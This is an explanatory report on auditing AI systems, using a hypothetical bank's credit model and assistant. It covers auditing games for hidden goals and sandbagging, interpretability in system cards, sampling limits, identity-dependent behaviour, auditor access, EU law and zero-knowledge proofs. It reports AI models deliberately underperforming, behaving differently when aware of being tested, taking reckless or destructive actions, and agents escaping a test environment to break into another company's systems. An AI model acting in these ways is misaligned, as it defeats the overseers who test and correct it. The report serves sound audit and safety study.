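| Changing internal activity to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

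The best tools were black-box. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on those trained most strongly not to confess. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

This conflicts with the earlier experiments less than it may seem to. The successful teams in the first game could search the training data, but the agent in AuditBench had no tool for doing so. That agent was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might make better use of the white-box tools. Even so, an auditor who can't interpret what these tools find gains little from access to the weights.

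A clean result from such a search is weak evidence that a model is safe. In another game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors searched for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. They initially judged only one of five models correctly and flagged all three harmless ones. In all of these experiments, researchers had planted the problems, which may be easier or harder to find than problems that arise by accident.

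An activation oracle can miss a fault if it was built from a model that has the same fault. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues with two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. They built an activation oracle from each. Each oracle was good at detecting the other model's fixation but tended to miss the fixation of the model it was built from. An auditor should therefore ask which model the developer built its oracle from, and preferably use one built from a model without the suspected fault.

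### Interpretability in system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic now includes evidence from inside the model in its cards. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, it described experiments with activation oracles and attribution graphs. In the June card for Claude Mythos 5, it reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. According to Anthropic, its internal analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

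These are the developer's examinations of its own model, not third-party audits, though an outside auditor could use them as leads. Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, advise treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive. Their example is a card's claim that a model viewed its way around a permission as legitimate. That claim is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it viewed the action as illegitimate, and the tools provide limited evidence of that. They also note that most of these case studies don't compare the tool's findings with what someone could learn by reading the transcript.

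The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, has a similar problem. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity during safety tests, and a judge scored how strongly an awareness of being tested seemed to shape the model's choices. The score was high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no information on whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore can't tell how far to discount the good results. The 43% figure is also a causal claim based on internal activity, so Karvonen and colleagues' caution applies to it.

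### What a random sample of prompts can prove

For robustness, the simplest measurement is to send the assistant a random sample of prompts and count the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If the auditor finds no failures in 3,000 random prompts, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, an assistant that receives 10 million similar requests could still fail up to 10,000 times. To lower the limit to one in a million, the auditor would need about 3 million prompts without a failure. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

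The judge's mistakes weaken the result further. If the judge detects only 80% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. If the assistant takes actions, the auditor also has to specify whether the rate is per step or per task, because a limit of 0.1% per step would allow a failure in up to 5% of 50-step tasks. Sampling whole tasks is better, although running and checking 3,000 of them would cost much more.

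The limit applies only to requests like those in the sample, and repeating a few prompts many times doesn't solve this. *Self-transparency failures in expert persona LLMs* reports 19,200 trials testing whether models assigned a professional or other role would disclose that they were AI. But each of the 16 models faced only 24 combinations of role and question, 50 times each. The study was designed to compare roles, and it found that models behaved very differently depending on the profession, which an auditor who tested only one role would have missed.

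Test prompts written by a machine may also be too uniform. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, studied how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI. In ambiguous situations, only 31% asked directly. Others asked, for example, whether the other party was married or could make a video call. It found that people's questions were much more diverse than machine-generated ones, even among direct questions. Whether a model disclosed that it was an AI also depended more on the wording and context than on the choice of model. The bank's auditor should therefore draw prompts from real conversations, with applicants' details removed, and include the bank's own instructions to the assistant.

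A deliberate search for failures doesn't show how common they are. Anthropic warns of this about its own searches, because the investigators keep adjusting the scenarios to the models they are testing. The auditor should report failures found by searching separately from estimates of how often failures occur.

### What formal certification covers

An exact certificate would rule out failures on every permitted input, including the rare failures that a sampling limit allows for. For language models, such certificates exist mainly for small networks and narrow tasks. The transformers in the 2026 verification contest's dedicated set had at most 76,000 parameters each. Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind AuditBench's main results, has about 70 billion, more than 900,000 times as many.

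The contest's proofs about reworded sentences were about classifiers, which sort text into categories rather than write it. Randomized smoothing can handle larger models, but it needs a meaningful measure of distance between sentences.

Another approach certifies a filter that checks requests before they reach the language model. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that removes words from a prompt, runs the filter on each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Suppose the procedure removes up to 20 words from the end, one at a time. If the filter would flag a harmful request by itself, nobody could get that request through by adding up to 20 words after it. The guarantee doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter would miss on their own. Removing more words also gives the filter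 more chances to block a harmless prompt by mistake.

A statistical certificate can cover free text, but it is essentially a limit based on sampling from a stated set of prompts. None of these methods could prove that the bank's assistant will give every applicant a true explanation. If the bank needs a guarantee, it could have the assistant copy the reasons for a refusal from the credit model's records and have ordinary software check that they match. The bank could then prove the narrower claim that the stated reasons match the records, but the assistant's answers would be less flexible.

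### When the answer depends on who is asking

A sampling limit also assumes that the model treats the auditor as it would treat anyone else. *User awareness in frontier models*, a Transluce study published in August 2026, found that this isn't always true. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks while changing the user's identity. They supplied the user's email address, as coding tools sometimes do, and a short note of the person's name and background.

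They used 280 identities in four equal groups:

- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers
- celebrities from outside AI
- ordinary Americans, as the baseline

The user's identity was not directly relevant to the four tasks. The model had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers, and respond to requests that might be harmful.

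For the well-known AI people, the model's stated confidence in its own behaviour fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points, and its estimated chance of solving a problem by 1.5 points. It also graded answers slightly more harshly, by 0.11 points out of 10. It refused borderline requests about as often as it did for ordinary users.

Some individuals had much larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's stated confidence fell by 5 points, and it treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often than for ordinary users. For Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising claims about AI, it treated them as suspicious 14 points more often. Because the effect varies from person to person, an auditor can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to every result.

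The effect also appears in models other than Claude. Zhong and colleagues compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. For 22 of the models, stated confidence in their own behaviour was lower when she was the user, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. When they tested all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, another company's model, different people produced the largest effects, so an auditor can't rely on a list of names to avoid.

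Reading the model's reasoning would rarely have revealed the effect. In the main experiment, the reasoning mentioned recognising the user in only 0.84% of trials. Older models' reasoning mentioned it more often, with a rate of 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the comparison across models. The rate was below 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models, although their behaviour still changed.

This weakens test results because auditors often use invented people and companies. Suppose the bank's auditor sends 3,000 prompts from an account in the audit firm's name and finds no failures. The 0.1% limit then describes how the assistant treats that firm. It might treat applicants the same way, but the test doesn't show that. If the assistant failed even one percentage point more often for applicants, its failure rate for them would be at least ten times the limit.

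The finding is less worrying for the bank than for a company whose users include politicians or AI researchers. Most of the bank's applicants are people the model wouldn't recognise, and the auditor can imitate them fairly well. Zhong and colleagues also found nothing obviously harmful in the situations they tested, and two of their measures relied on what the model said about itself rather than what it did. They worry that models might later adapt to users in more harmful ways, such as by manipulating powerful people.

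The auditor can check for the problem by sending the same prompts under several identities, but this takes a large sample when failures are rare. The auditor would need about 23,500 prompts under each identity to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%. Detecting differences in common behaviours, such as asking the applicant to justify her question, takes far fewer prompts.

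Making tests more realistic should also help. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real instructions, tools and code from deployed systems. Its transcripts became much harder to distinguish from real use, with their realism score rising from 4.6% to 32.8%, but a large gap remained. How often the tested models cheated on their tasks didn't change significantly, so unrealistic tests don't always give misleading results.

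Experts disagree about whether auditors should rely on real conversations instead. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples of real use don't let auditors anticipate new problems. The bank's auditor could test the assistant before launch and then, if the bank is willing to share conversations and applicants' privacy allows it, check a random sample each month.

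## How much access do auditors need, and what stands in the way?

An auditor can estimate how often the bank's assistant fails by sending it messages. Proving that a rounding error can't change a loan decision, or finding out which past loans the credit model learned from, requires weights or data that the developer normally keeps confidential. Researchers disagree about how much of this an audit requires, and developers have reasons for withholding it, some of them good.

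### The access each measurement needs

Casper and colleagues matched common evaluation techniques to the access each one requires. For the main measurements of the bank's models, the match looks like this:

| Measurement | Least access needed | What further access would add |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution from queries (sampled SHAP, LIME) | Black-box | Weights allow fast, exact results for some models |
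| Attribution from gradients (integrated gradients) | White-box | Training data helps the auditor choose a realistic baseline |
| Sampling certificates (randomized smoothing, limits on failure rates) | Black-box | Usage records show whether the sample resembles real use |
| Formal certificates (bound propagation) | White-box | Source code shows how the system rounds numbers and fills in blanks |
| Checks of training data | Outside-the-box | Queries show whether a flaw in the data affects decisions |

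Where the table calls for white-box access, a restricted form can be enough. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any computation on the model but not copy its weights. This suits gradients and formal certificates because the auditor needs only the results.

### The case against black-box audits

As of 2024, publicly known outside audits of the most advanced AI systems had relied mainly on black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued that year that this leaves auditors guessing where to look, because nobody can try every possible input. Suppose someone at the developer had secretly trained the credit model to approve anyone with a stated income of exactly $61,337. An auditor who sent 10,000 random applications would probably never use that figure.

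With black-box access, auditors also can't tell which part of a system produced an answer. If the bank's assistant declines to reveal another customer's details, the language model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. If only the filter protects those details, an attacker who gets around it could obtain them. And a developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass the test without fixing the underlying fault.

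With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to search for damaging inputs. Researchers have used this method to design attacks on open models, whose weights they could see, and several of those attacks proved to be among the most effective against closed models.

Auditors can also look inside a model for evidence that a fault is absent. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an auditor suspects that a language model panders to users' political views. Transcripts can show only that it didn't do so in the conversations tested. If nothing in the model's internal activity distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, that would be stronger evidence that it doesn't pander. White-box access also lets auditors train the model further, which can bring back harmful abilities that the developer suppressed but didn't remove.

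Outside-the-box access helps auditors choose their tests. If the developer's own tests covered income errors but not missing data from the credit bureau, the auditor can start with the missing data.

Casper and colleagues conclude that audit reports should disclose the auditor's access and methods, and that more thorough audits need more access. They warn that a poor audit can give regulators false confidence in a system that needs closer scrutiny.

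### When queries are enough

In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues take a more relaxed view of how much access auditors need. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and full access to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. A crash test shows how the whole car behaves, and the tester doesn't need to be an engineer. They consider access to the finished model more useful than access to its training data, because the same data can produce either a discriminatory model or a fair one.

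Much of this disagreement is about what the audit is for. A regulator can find out with queries alone how many refusals would be reversed if the postcode were different. Queries are less useful for finding a rare hidden trigger or working out whether the developer was careless with its data.

The experiments by Goyal and colleagues, in which small neural networks acted as auditors, also show that the access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is testing. Access mattered most for spotting false responses, but queries and computing power mattered more for comparing how a classifier treats two groups.

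In a third task, the auditing network had to detect lies by four large language models. Access to one hidden layer of the model was crucial, but access to further layers was not. For types of lies the network hadn't been trained on, more access sometimes didn't help, but more computing power still did.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain with these resources. If a developer refuses to show its model's internals, the auditor could ask for more queries instead. This could work for a postcode test, but bound propagation needs the model's weights, and no realistic number of queries would replace them. The experiments show only the minimum that each level of access can achieve, since a better auditing method might achieve more with the same access.

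### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of how much confidence an audit deserves. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Each level gives auditors all the access of the level below it, plus more.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor might conclude | What the audit could miss |
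|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through an API (a programming interface), and some internal documents, usually for a few weeks | Three weeks of testing produced no sign that the system can reliably help with new cyberattacks | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of training logs, incident records, and the system without its safeguards, for months | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
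| AAL-3, high | All models, their weights and training data, with continuous monitoring for years | The company has hidden no training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records of hardware and software, plus unannounced inspections by several teams | The company has kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

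At AAL-1, auditors largely rely on the company's statements about what they can't test. At AAL-2, they base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, and check that the model they examined is the one in use. The bank's regulator would need at least that check before relying on a postcode test. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of such models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

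Brundage and colleagues regard the top two levels as not yet feasible, for three reasons. The first is that to rule out deception, an auditor has to know that the company has withheld nothing important. This is difficult because even a small act can have large consequences, such as an employee switching off a safety feature or carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. They suggest rewards for whistleblowers and "compute accounting", which tracks what a company's chips were used for to make it harder for the company to train a model secretly.

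The second problem is secrecy, because the information that would reassure a sceptic is often the most sensitive. Arms-control negotiators face the same difficulty, since an inspector who can confirm a warhead's design may also learn how to build one. The third problem is continuous monitoring, because a company can change its system moments after the auditor approves it. The higher levels therefore need equipment that detects changes without revealing anything else.

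In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. They described both dates as uncertain.

### What EU authorities can demand

The European Commission's *Article 74* gives the authorities that enforce the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems a legal right to the developer's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as they need them for their work. For the bank's credit model, that authority would normally be the financial supervisor.

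Source code is harder to obtain. The supervisor has to make a reasoned request and meet two conditions. The code must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and the supervisor must have exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. The supervisor would struggle to meet the first condition today, because those requirements don't apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

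The article doesn't mention weights. A neural network's source code reveals little about how the model treats a postcode, because that depends on the weights. A developer could argue that it has to give the supervisor the code but not the weights. The supervisor might then use its powers under the EU's general law on product checks, which the article leaves intact.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* is more explicit about what a notified body can see when it assesses a system before sale. The body gets the data sets where relevant, can require more tests from the developer, and must run its own if the developer's tests don't satisfy it. It can also enter the premises where the developer designs and tests the system. If every other reasonable method has proved insufficient, it can request the trained model and its relevant parameters, subject to the law on trade secrets. These powers don't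 apply to the bank's model, because developers of credit-scoring systems assess their own systems.

The European Commission's AI Office has stronger rights over general-purpose models, such as the one behind the bank's assistant. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model to judge compliance, if the information it has demanded from the developer isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and the fines for refusal. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the separate power to demand information the foundation of the enforcement system, since the office can't judge compliance without reliable facts about a model.

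*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lets the European Commission ask for a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators do. Otherwise the developer could learn what the Commission was looking for and prepare the model for it.

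The Commission can therefore demand the weights of the model behind a chatbot, while the bank's supervisor has no clear right to the weights of the model that refused the applicant. Private auditors don't have any of these rights unless an authority appoints them or they act as a notified body. Otherwise, their access depends on a contract or another law, such as the one in Illinois.

### Trade secrets

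Developers fear that an auditor who sees enough could help a competitor copy their product. Cen and colleagues agree that anyone with the training data, the training procedure and the model could recreate the system, and they think the training procedure reveals the most. They also suggest limiting the number of queries, because a very large number could reveal how the model works.

Such a limit wouldn't protect a simple model. Suppose the credit model is a scorecard that multiplies 20 features by fixed weights and adds a starting score. An auditor could work out all 21 unknown numbers from the exact scores of 21 well-chosen applications. The random postcode test described earlier takes 598, so any limit strict enough to keep this scorecard secret would rule out the audit. A limit could protect a more complicated model and still leave the auditor enough queries.

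Other industries let outsiders see secrets under controlled conditions. A company considering buying another may use a "clean team", whose members read the confidential files but stay out of decisions where they could misuse them. Brundage and colleagues propose similar arrangements for AI, in which auditors work on the company's premises and each sees only part of the material. They acknowledge that companies may still worry about sharing an auditor with their competitors.

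Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, because AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. They also propose letting developers object to particular requests, with a process for settling disputes. With such protections, trade secrecy is a weak reason to keep a model from an auditor, though it is still a good reason not to publish one.

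### Theft of weights

Anyone who steals a language model's weights can run the model without its safeguards, so a theft could endanger the public as well as the developer's business. Casper and colleagues propose keeping the weights on the developer's servers. Auditors could run tests remotely through an interface or work on site in a secure room. Nuclear regulation offers a precedent for site visits, as the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

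A remote interface needs careful design because its outputs can reveal the model's weights. For example, if it returned a weight multiplied by a number the auditor already knew, the auditor could recover the weight by division. A simple rule such as "never share weights" would not prevent this, and it would also block requests for a small share of the weights, which are unlikely to pose a serious risk.

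The developer shouldn't see the auditor's tests either, because it could train the model to pass them. A secure enclave, an isolated area of a chip, can protect both sides. According to Brundage and colleagues, the privacy-software organisation OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in public use.

### Personal data

The credit model's training data includes real people's debts and missed payments, and privacy law may prevent the developer from giving it to an auditor. The AI Act partly addresses this by allowing authorities to examine data remotely, subject to security safeguards, instead of taking copies.

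Casper and colleagues describe a version that could also work for private auditors. The auditor writes tests using an imitation of the model and data, and the developer then runs those tests on the real ones. The auditor might get back only summary figures, such as the refusal rate in each postcode. But if only one person in a postcode had applied, the rate would reveal the bank's decision about them, so the developer would have to leave out very small groups.

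Restricting auditors to queries doesn't remove the privacy risk. Goyal and colleagues note that people can extract training data from a model through an API alone.

### Contracts and terms of service

Outside evaluators usually work under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can use these contracts to influence an assessment's timing and scope, and whether it is published. A company has legitimate reasons to set terms, such as keeping an unreleased product confidential, but it can also use those terms to avoid awkward questions.

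An investigation at OpenAI shows how tightly a company can restrict outside investigators. After OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven questions, agreed in advance. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. This was an investigation of one incident rather than an audit, but the researchers had less access to the main model than an AAL-1 auditor would expect.

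AI companies may close the accounts of auditors who work without a contract, or threaten them with legal action. The companies' terms of service forbid many kinds of misuse, and a researcher who tests whether a model will help with a crime can look just like a criminal.

Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms for invited auditors and "safe harbours" for testing in good faith. A safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits and account closures if they followed disclosed rules, reported problems responsibly and didn't misuse what they found. Companies could promise this without waiting for legislation, as many already do for people who report security flaws. The protection would have to be narrow, or the public could have nobody to hold liable when an audited system causes harm.

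Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records. This would discourage companies from refusing, at least where they need a favourable report.

### Cost and scarce expertise

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Automation and shared infrastructure could lower these costs over time, but they note that spending more on computing power for audits might cancel out the savings. They suggest the higher levels may suit the most worrying risks, or companies with strong incentives to cut corners. A small credit model should be much cheaper to test, because running it hundreds of thousands of times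 takes little computing power.

Qualified people may be harder to find than money. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team, and that the work of any role without a counterpart can't be audited. By that standard, even the credit model might require a data engineer, a statistician and a lending specialist.

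Many experts on the most advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it, and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar only lead auditors from owning shares directly in the audited company and require everyone else to disclose theirs. They also propose accrediting auditors, training academic researchers for the work, and letting a lead auditor hire specialist firms. These measures would take time, and a law that required many audits at once could encourage superficial ones.

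### Components that belong to other companies

A bank that uses another firm's model can give auditors access only to the parts of the system it holds. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that a company in this position typically has the prompts, usage logs and records of the system's actions, but not the weights or training data. An outside regulator may start with only the inputs and outputs, and needs the model owner's cooperation to see anything more.

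The developer doesn't have all the evidence either. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside users may see behaviour that never arises in controlled tests. For the home-loan system, the developer has the weights, the bank has the applications, and the credit bureau knows how it compiled the payment history. Owotogbe and colleagues count logs and monitoring records as evidence for a robustness audit, so the auditor may have to collect evidence from all three.

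The bank has the most influence over its suppliers before it signs a contract. It could refuse to buy a model unless the developer agrees to let auditors examine it, and require its salary-checking service to keep records of failures. A small bank may not be able to insist on these terms, especially with the company behind its language model. A regulator with its own right of access can go directly to the owner.

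### How much companies disclose

Auditors without special access depend on what developers publish, and developers of general-purpose models appear to be publishing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of transparency, such as whether they disclose the sources of their training data. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

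The fall in the average score overstates the change in companies' behaviour. According to the project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made several indicators more demanding and added four companies that scored low. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

But some of the decline is real. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse in 2025, and some withdrew information they had disclosed. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs revealed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a transparency report fell from 74% to 30%.

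The gaps include much of what an auditor would want. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three others scored zero for basic information about the model itself, such as its size and design. Most companies published test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

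Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide pressures. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* suggests that competition makes companies more restrictive, which would increase demand for black-box methods.

The index measures what companies tell the public, so a company with a low score might still be open with an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. A researcher or consumer group without such an agreement would have to start from the public record, which contains little about most of the companies in the index. The index doesn't cover credit-scoring firms like the bank's developer.

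## Can an auditor check a model that stays secret and keeps changing?

The developer of the bank's credit model could refuse to show anyone its weights, and could replace the model the day after an audit. An auditor therefore needs to check claims about a model without seeing its weights, and to tell whether the model in use is still the one that passed. Cryptography can help with both tasks. Statistical tests can help detect a replacement when the company running the model won't cooperate.

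### Committing to a model

A commitment binds the developer to one model without revealing it. The developer feeds the weights and a secret random number into a public formula and publishes the short code it produces. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the weights, and the developer can't feasibly find a second model with the same code. Without the random number, a competitor could guess what a simple scorecard contained, calculate the code for each guess and see which one matched.

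Suppose the developer publishes a code in January, the bank refuses the applicant in March, and she complains in June. If the developer shows the auditor the archived model, the auditor can recalculate the code and confirm that this is the January model. But this check requires access to the weights, and it doesn't show that the bank used this model in March. To solve both problems, the developer needs a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

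### Proving a score without showing the weights

A scorecard with two secret weights shows how such a proof can work. It adds 3 points for each $1,000 of income and subtracts 4 for each $1,000 of debt. An applicant with an income of $60,000 and debts of $20,000 scores 100, and the developer wants to prove this.

1. The developer picks a random "mask" for each weight, say 17 and 52, and commits to the weights and the masks.
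2. It states the applicant's score, 100, and the score that the masks would give her, which is 17 × 60 + 52 × 20 = 2,060.
3. The auditor picks a random number, say 7.
4. The developer multiplies each weight by 7, adds the mask, and reveals the results: 17 + 7 × 3 = 38, and 52 − 7 × 4 = 24.
5. The auditor checks that 38 × 60 + 24 × 20 equals 2,060 + 7 × 100. Both come to 2,760.

The auditor also checks that 38 and 24 fit the commitments. Some types of commitment can be checked this way without being opened. Because the auditor doesn't know the masks, 38 and 24 don't reveal the weights. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock's, so that the revealed numbers are equally likely whatever the weights are. To pass with a false score of 90, the developer would have had to guess the auditor's number before stating the totals. Real systems choose that number from so many possibilities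 that a correct guess is practically impossible.

The proof hides only what the score itself doesn't reveal, so someone with enough exact scores could still work out a simple scorecard.

Neural networks are harder to handle because some of their steps aren't simple sums and products, and because most proof systems work only with whole numbers. Developers therefore round the weights and use tables of precalculated values for the steps that aren't sums and products.

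*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) describes how these pieces fit together in an audit. The company commits to its model and proves to the auditor that the model meets the criteria. The auditor can sign the commitment, and the company then gives each customer a proof that the committed model produced their result. If the bank's developer retrained the model, it would have to publish a new commitment, so everyone could see that the model had changed, though not how.

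### Proving an explanation with ExpProof

A company that keeps its model secret can mislead people about the reasons for its decisions, for example by making decisions with one model and explaining them with another, or by changing the settings of the explanation method until the reasons look harmless. Yadav and colleagues' system, ExpProof, is meant to prevent this when the explanations come from LIME, which explains a decision by fitting a simple formula to the model's outputs on altered copies of the application.

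The bank first commits to the model's weights and a secret random number. It does this once, before any applicant asks for an explanation. The model's general design is public, and the LIME settings are either public or part of the commitment.

When the applicant asks for an explanation, she or her software sends a random number. The sum of her number and the bank's determines which altered copies of her application LIME uses, so neither side controls the choice. If the bank chose the copies alone, it could try thousands of sets and keep one for which the postcode didn't appear among the main reasons.

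The bank then runs the model on her application and on all the copies (300 in the main experiments), fits LIME's formula, and reports the five features with the largest coefficients. It attaches a proof that the copies came from the joint random number, that the committed model produced every output, and that the formula fits those outputs about as well as any such formula could.

Proving the last point by repeating the whole fitting process would be slow. Instead, the bank supplies a second set of numbers from which anyone can calculate a lower limit on the fitting error, below which no formula could go. If

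error of the bank's formula − lower limit ≤ ε

for some small agreed ε, the bank's formula must be within ε of the best possible one. Checking this takes much less work than finding the formula.

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three public datasets, two of them about credit, with 14 to 23 features. The neural networks had two layers of 16 neurons each, so they had only several hundred weights, and the random forests had five or six decision trees. On a server with 64 processors, a proof for a neural network took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to verify, and was about 13 kilobytes. For the random forests, a typical proof took about 2 minutes to generate and 0.14 seconds to verify. At 1.5 minutes each, the bank could prove 400 explanations in ten hours.

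Standard LIME reveals little about a rejected applicant who is far from the cut-off, because the model also rejects all the altered copies of the application. ExpProof includes a variant that searches for a nearby application the model would approve and explains the decision there. The explanations were at least as faithful as those from standard LIME, but a proof took nearly 5 minutes for neural networks and 8.5 minutes for random forests.

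### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid ExpProof proof shows that the bank followed the agreed procedure. It doesn't show that LIME describes the model well near this applicant, or that LIME was a better choice than SHAP, which might have ranked her postcode higher. The regulator still has to choose the method and its settings before the bank commits to them.

A company could also commit to a model trained to make biased decisions while producing innocent-looking explanations. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof can't prevent this, and they suggest adding a proof of how the company trained the model. An auditor could also run the postcode test on the committed model.

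The proof also does not show that the applicant's data were correct. If the credit bureau recorded a late payment that never happened, the bank could still produce a valid proof that late payments were the main reason it refused her.

Finally, the proof covers a version of the model with weights rounded to four decimal places, which was about 1% less accurate than the original. The bank would have to use this version for its real decisions, because the proof doesn't cover the original.

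Within these limits, ExpProof is better than taking the bank's word. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg showed that outsiders may need an enormous number of cases to catch false explanations by comparing them with decisions. With ExpProof, a single applicant can check in a fraction of a second that the bank computed her explanation as promised.

### Proofs of robustness and fairness

An auditor normally needs a model's weights to prove that no small change in the input would alter a decision. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, remove this requirement with a system called PANDA. The developer calculates bounds on the network's output with CROWN, an established form of bound propagation, and then proves in zero knowledge that the bounds are correct. The search for good bounds is the slowest part of the calculation, but it takes place outside the proof, which only has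 to confirm the result.

PANDA handled a network with 2.9 million parameters, taking 5 minutes to generate a proof and 10 seconds to verify it. An earlier system for fairness, a related property, could handle only about 100 parameters. The bank could use PANDA to show the applicant that no income error of up to 2% would have changed her refusal, without revealing any of the model's weights.

Each proof covers one application and takes 5 minutes, so proving all 10,000 of last year's decisions would take almost 35 days on one machine, although a typical credit model is much smaller than the network in the experiment. CROWN's bounds can also be too wide for a developer to prove a true claim, so a missing proof isn't evidence of a fault.

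Some systems prove facts about training instead. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Confidential-PROFITT, which lets a company prove that it trained a decision tree under fairness constraints while keeping the tree and the training data secret. This could suit a lender whose regulator has specified a fairness constraint. But a tree can satisfy the constraint on old loans and still treat this year's applicants less fairly.

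### Proofs about whole audits and language models

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) proposes ZKMLOps, a framework that organises such proofs into repeatable audit steps. The paper applies the framework to a financial-risk case but leaves dataset fairness and robustness against attacks for future work.

Luck and colleagues found that a valid proof about test data may not hold for new data if the developer knew the test data in advance. They propose using test data independent of both the model and its training data, which means an auditor can't keep reusing a set the developer has seen.

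In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use this order to audit a language model. The auditor first chooses a measure and an acceptable range for the result. The auditor reveals the test texts only after the developer has committed to the model. The developer then runs the model on the texts and proves the result.

The measure could be a gap between two groups. For the bank's assistant, the auditor might write one set of conversations in which applicants mention one neighbourhood and a matching set with another, each ending in the same truthful explanation. The result would be

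gap = L(first set) − L(second set)

where L measures how unlikely the model considers the truthful explanations. A gap far from zero would suggest that the neighbourhood affects how readily the assistant tells the truth. It wouldn't show what the assistant would write if left to choose its own words.

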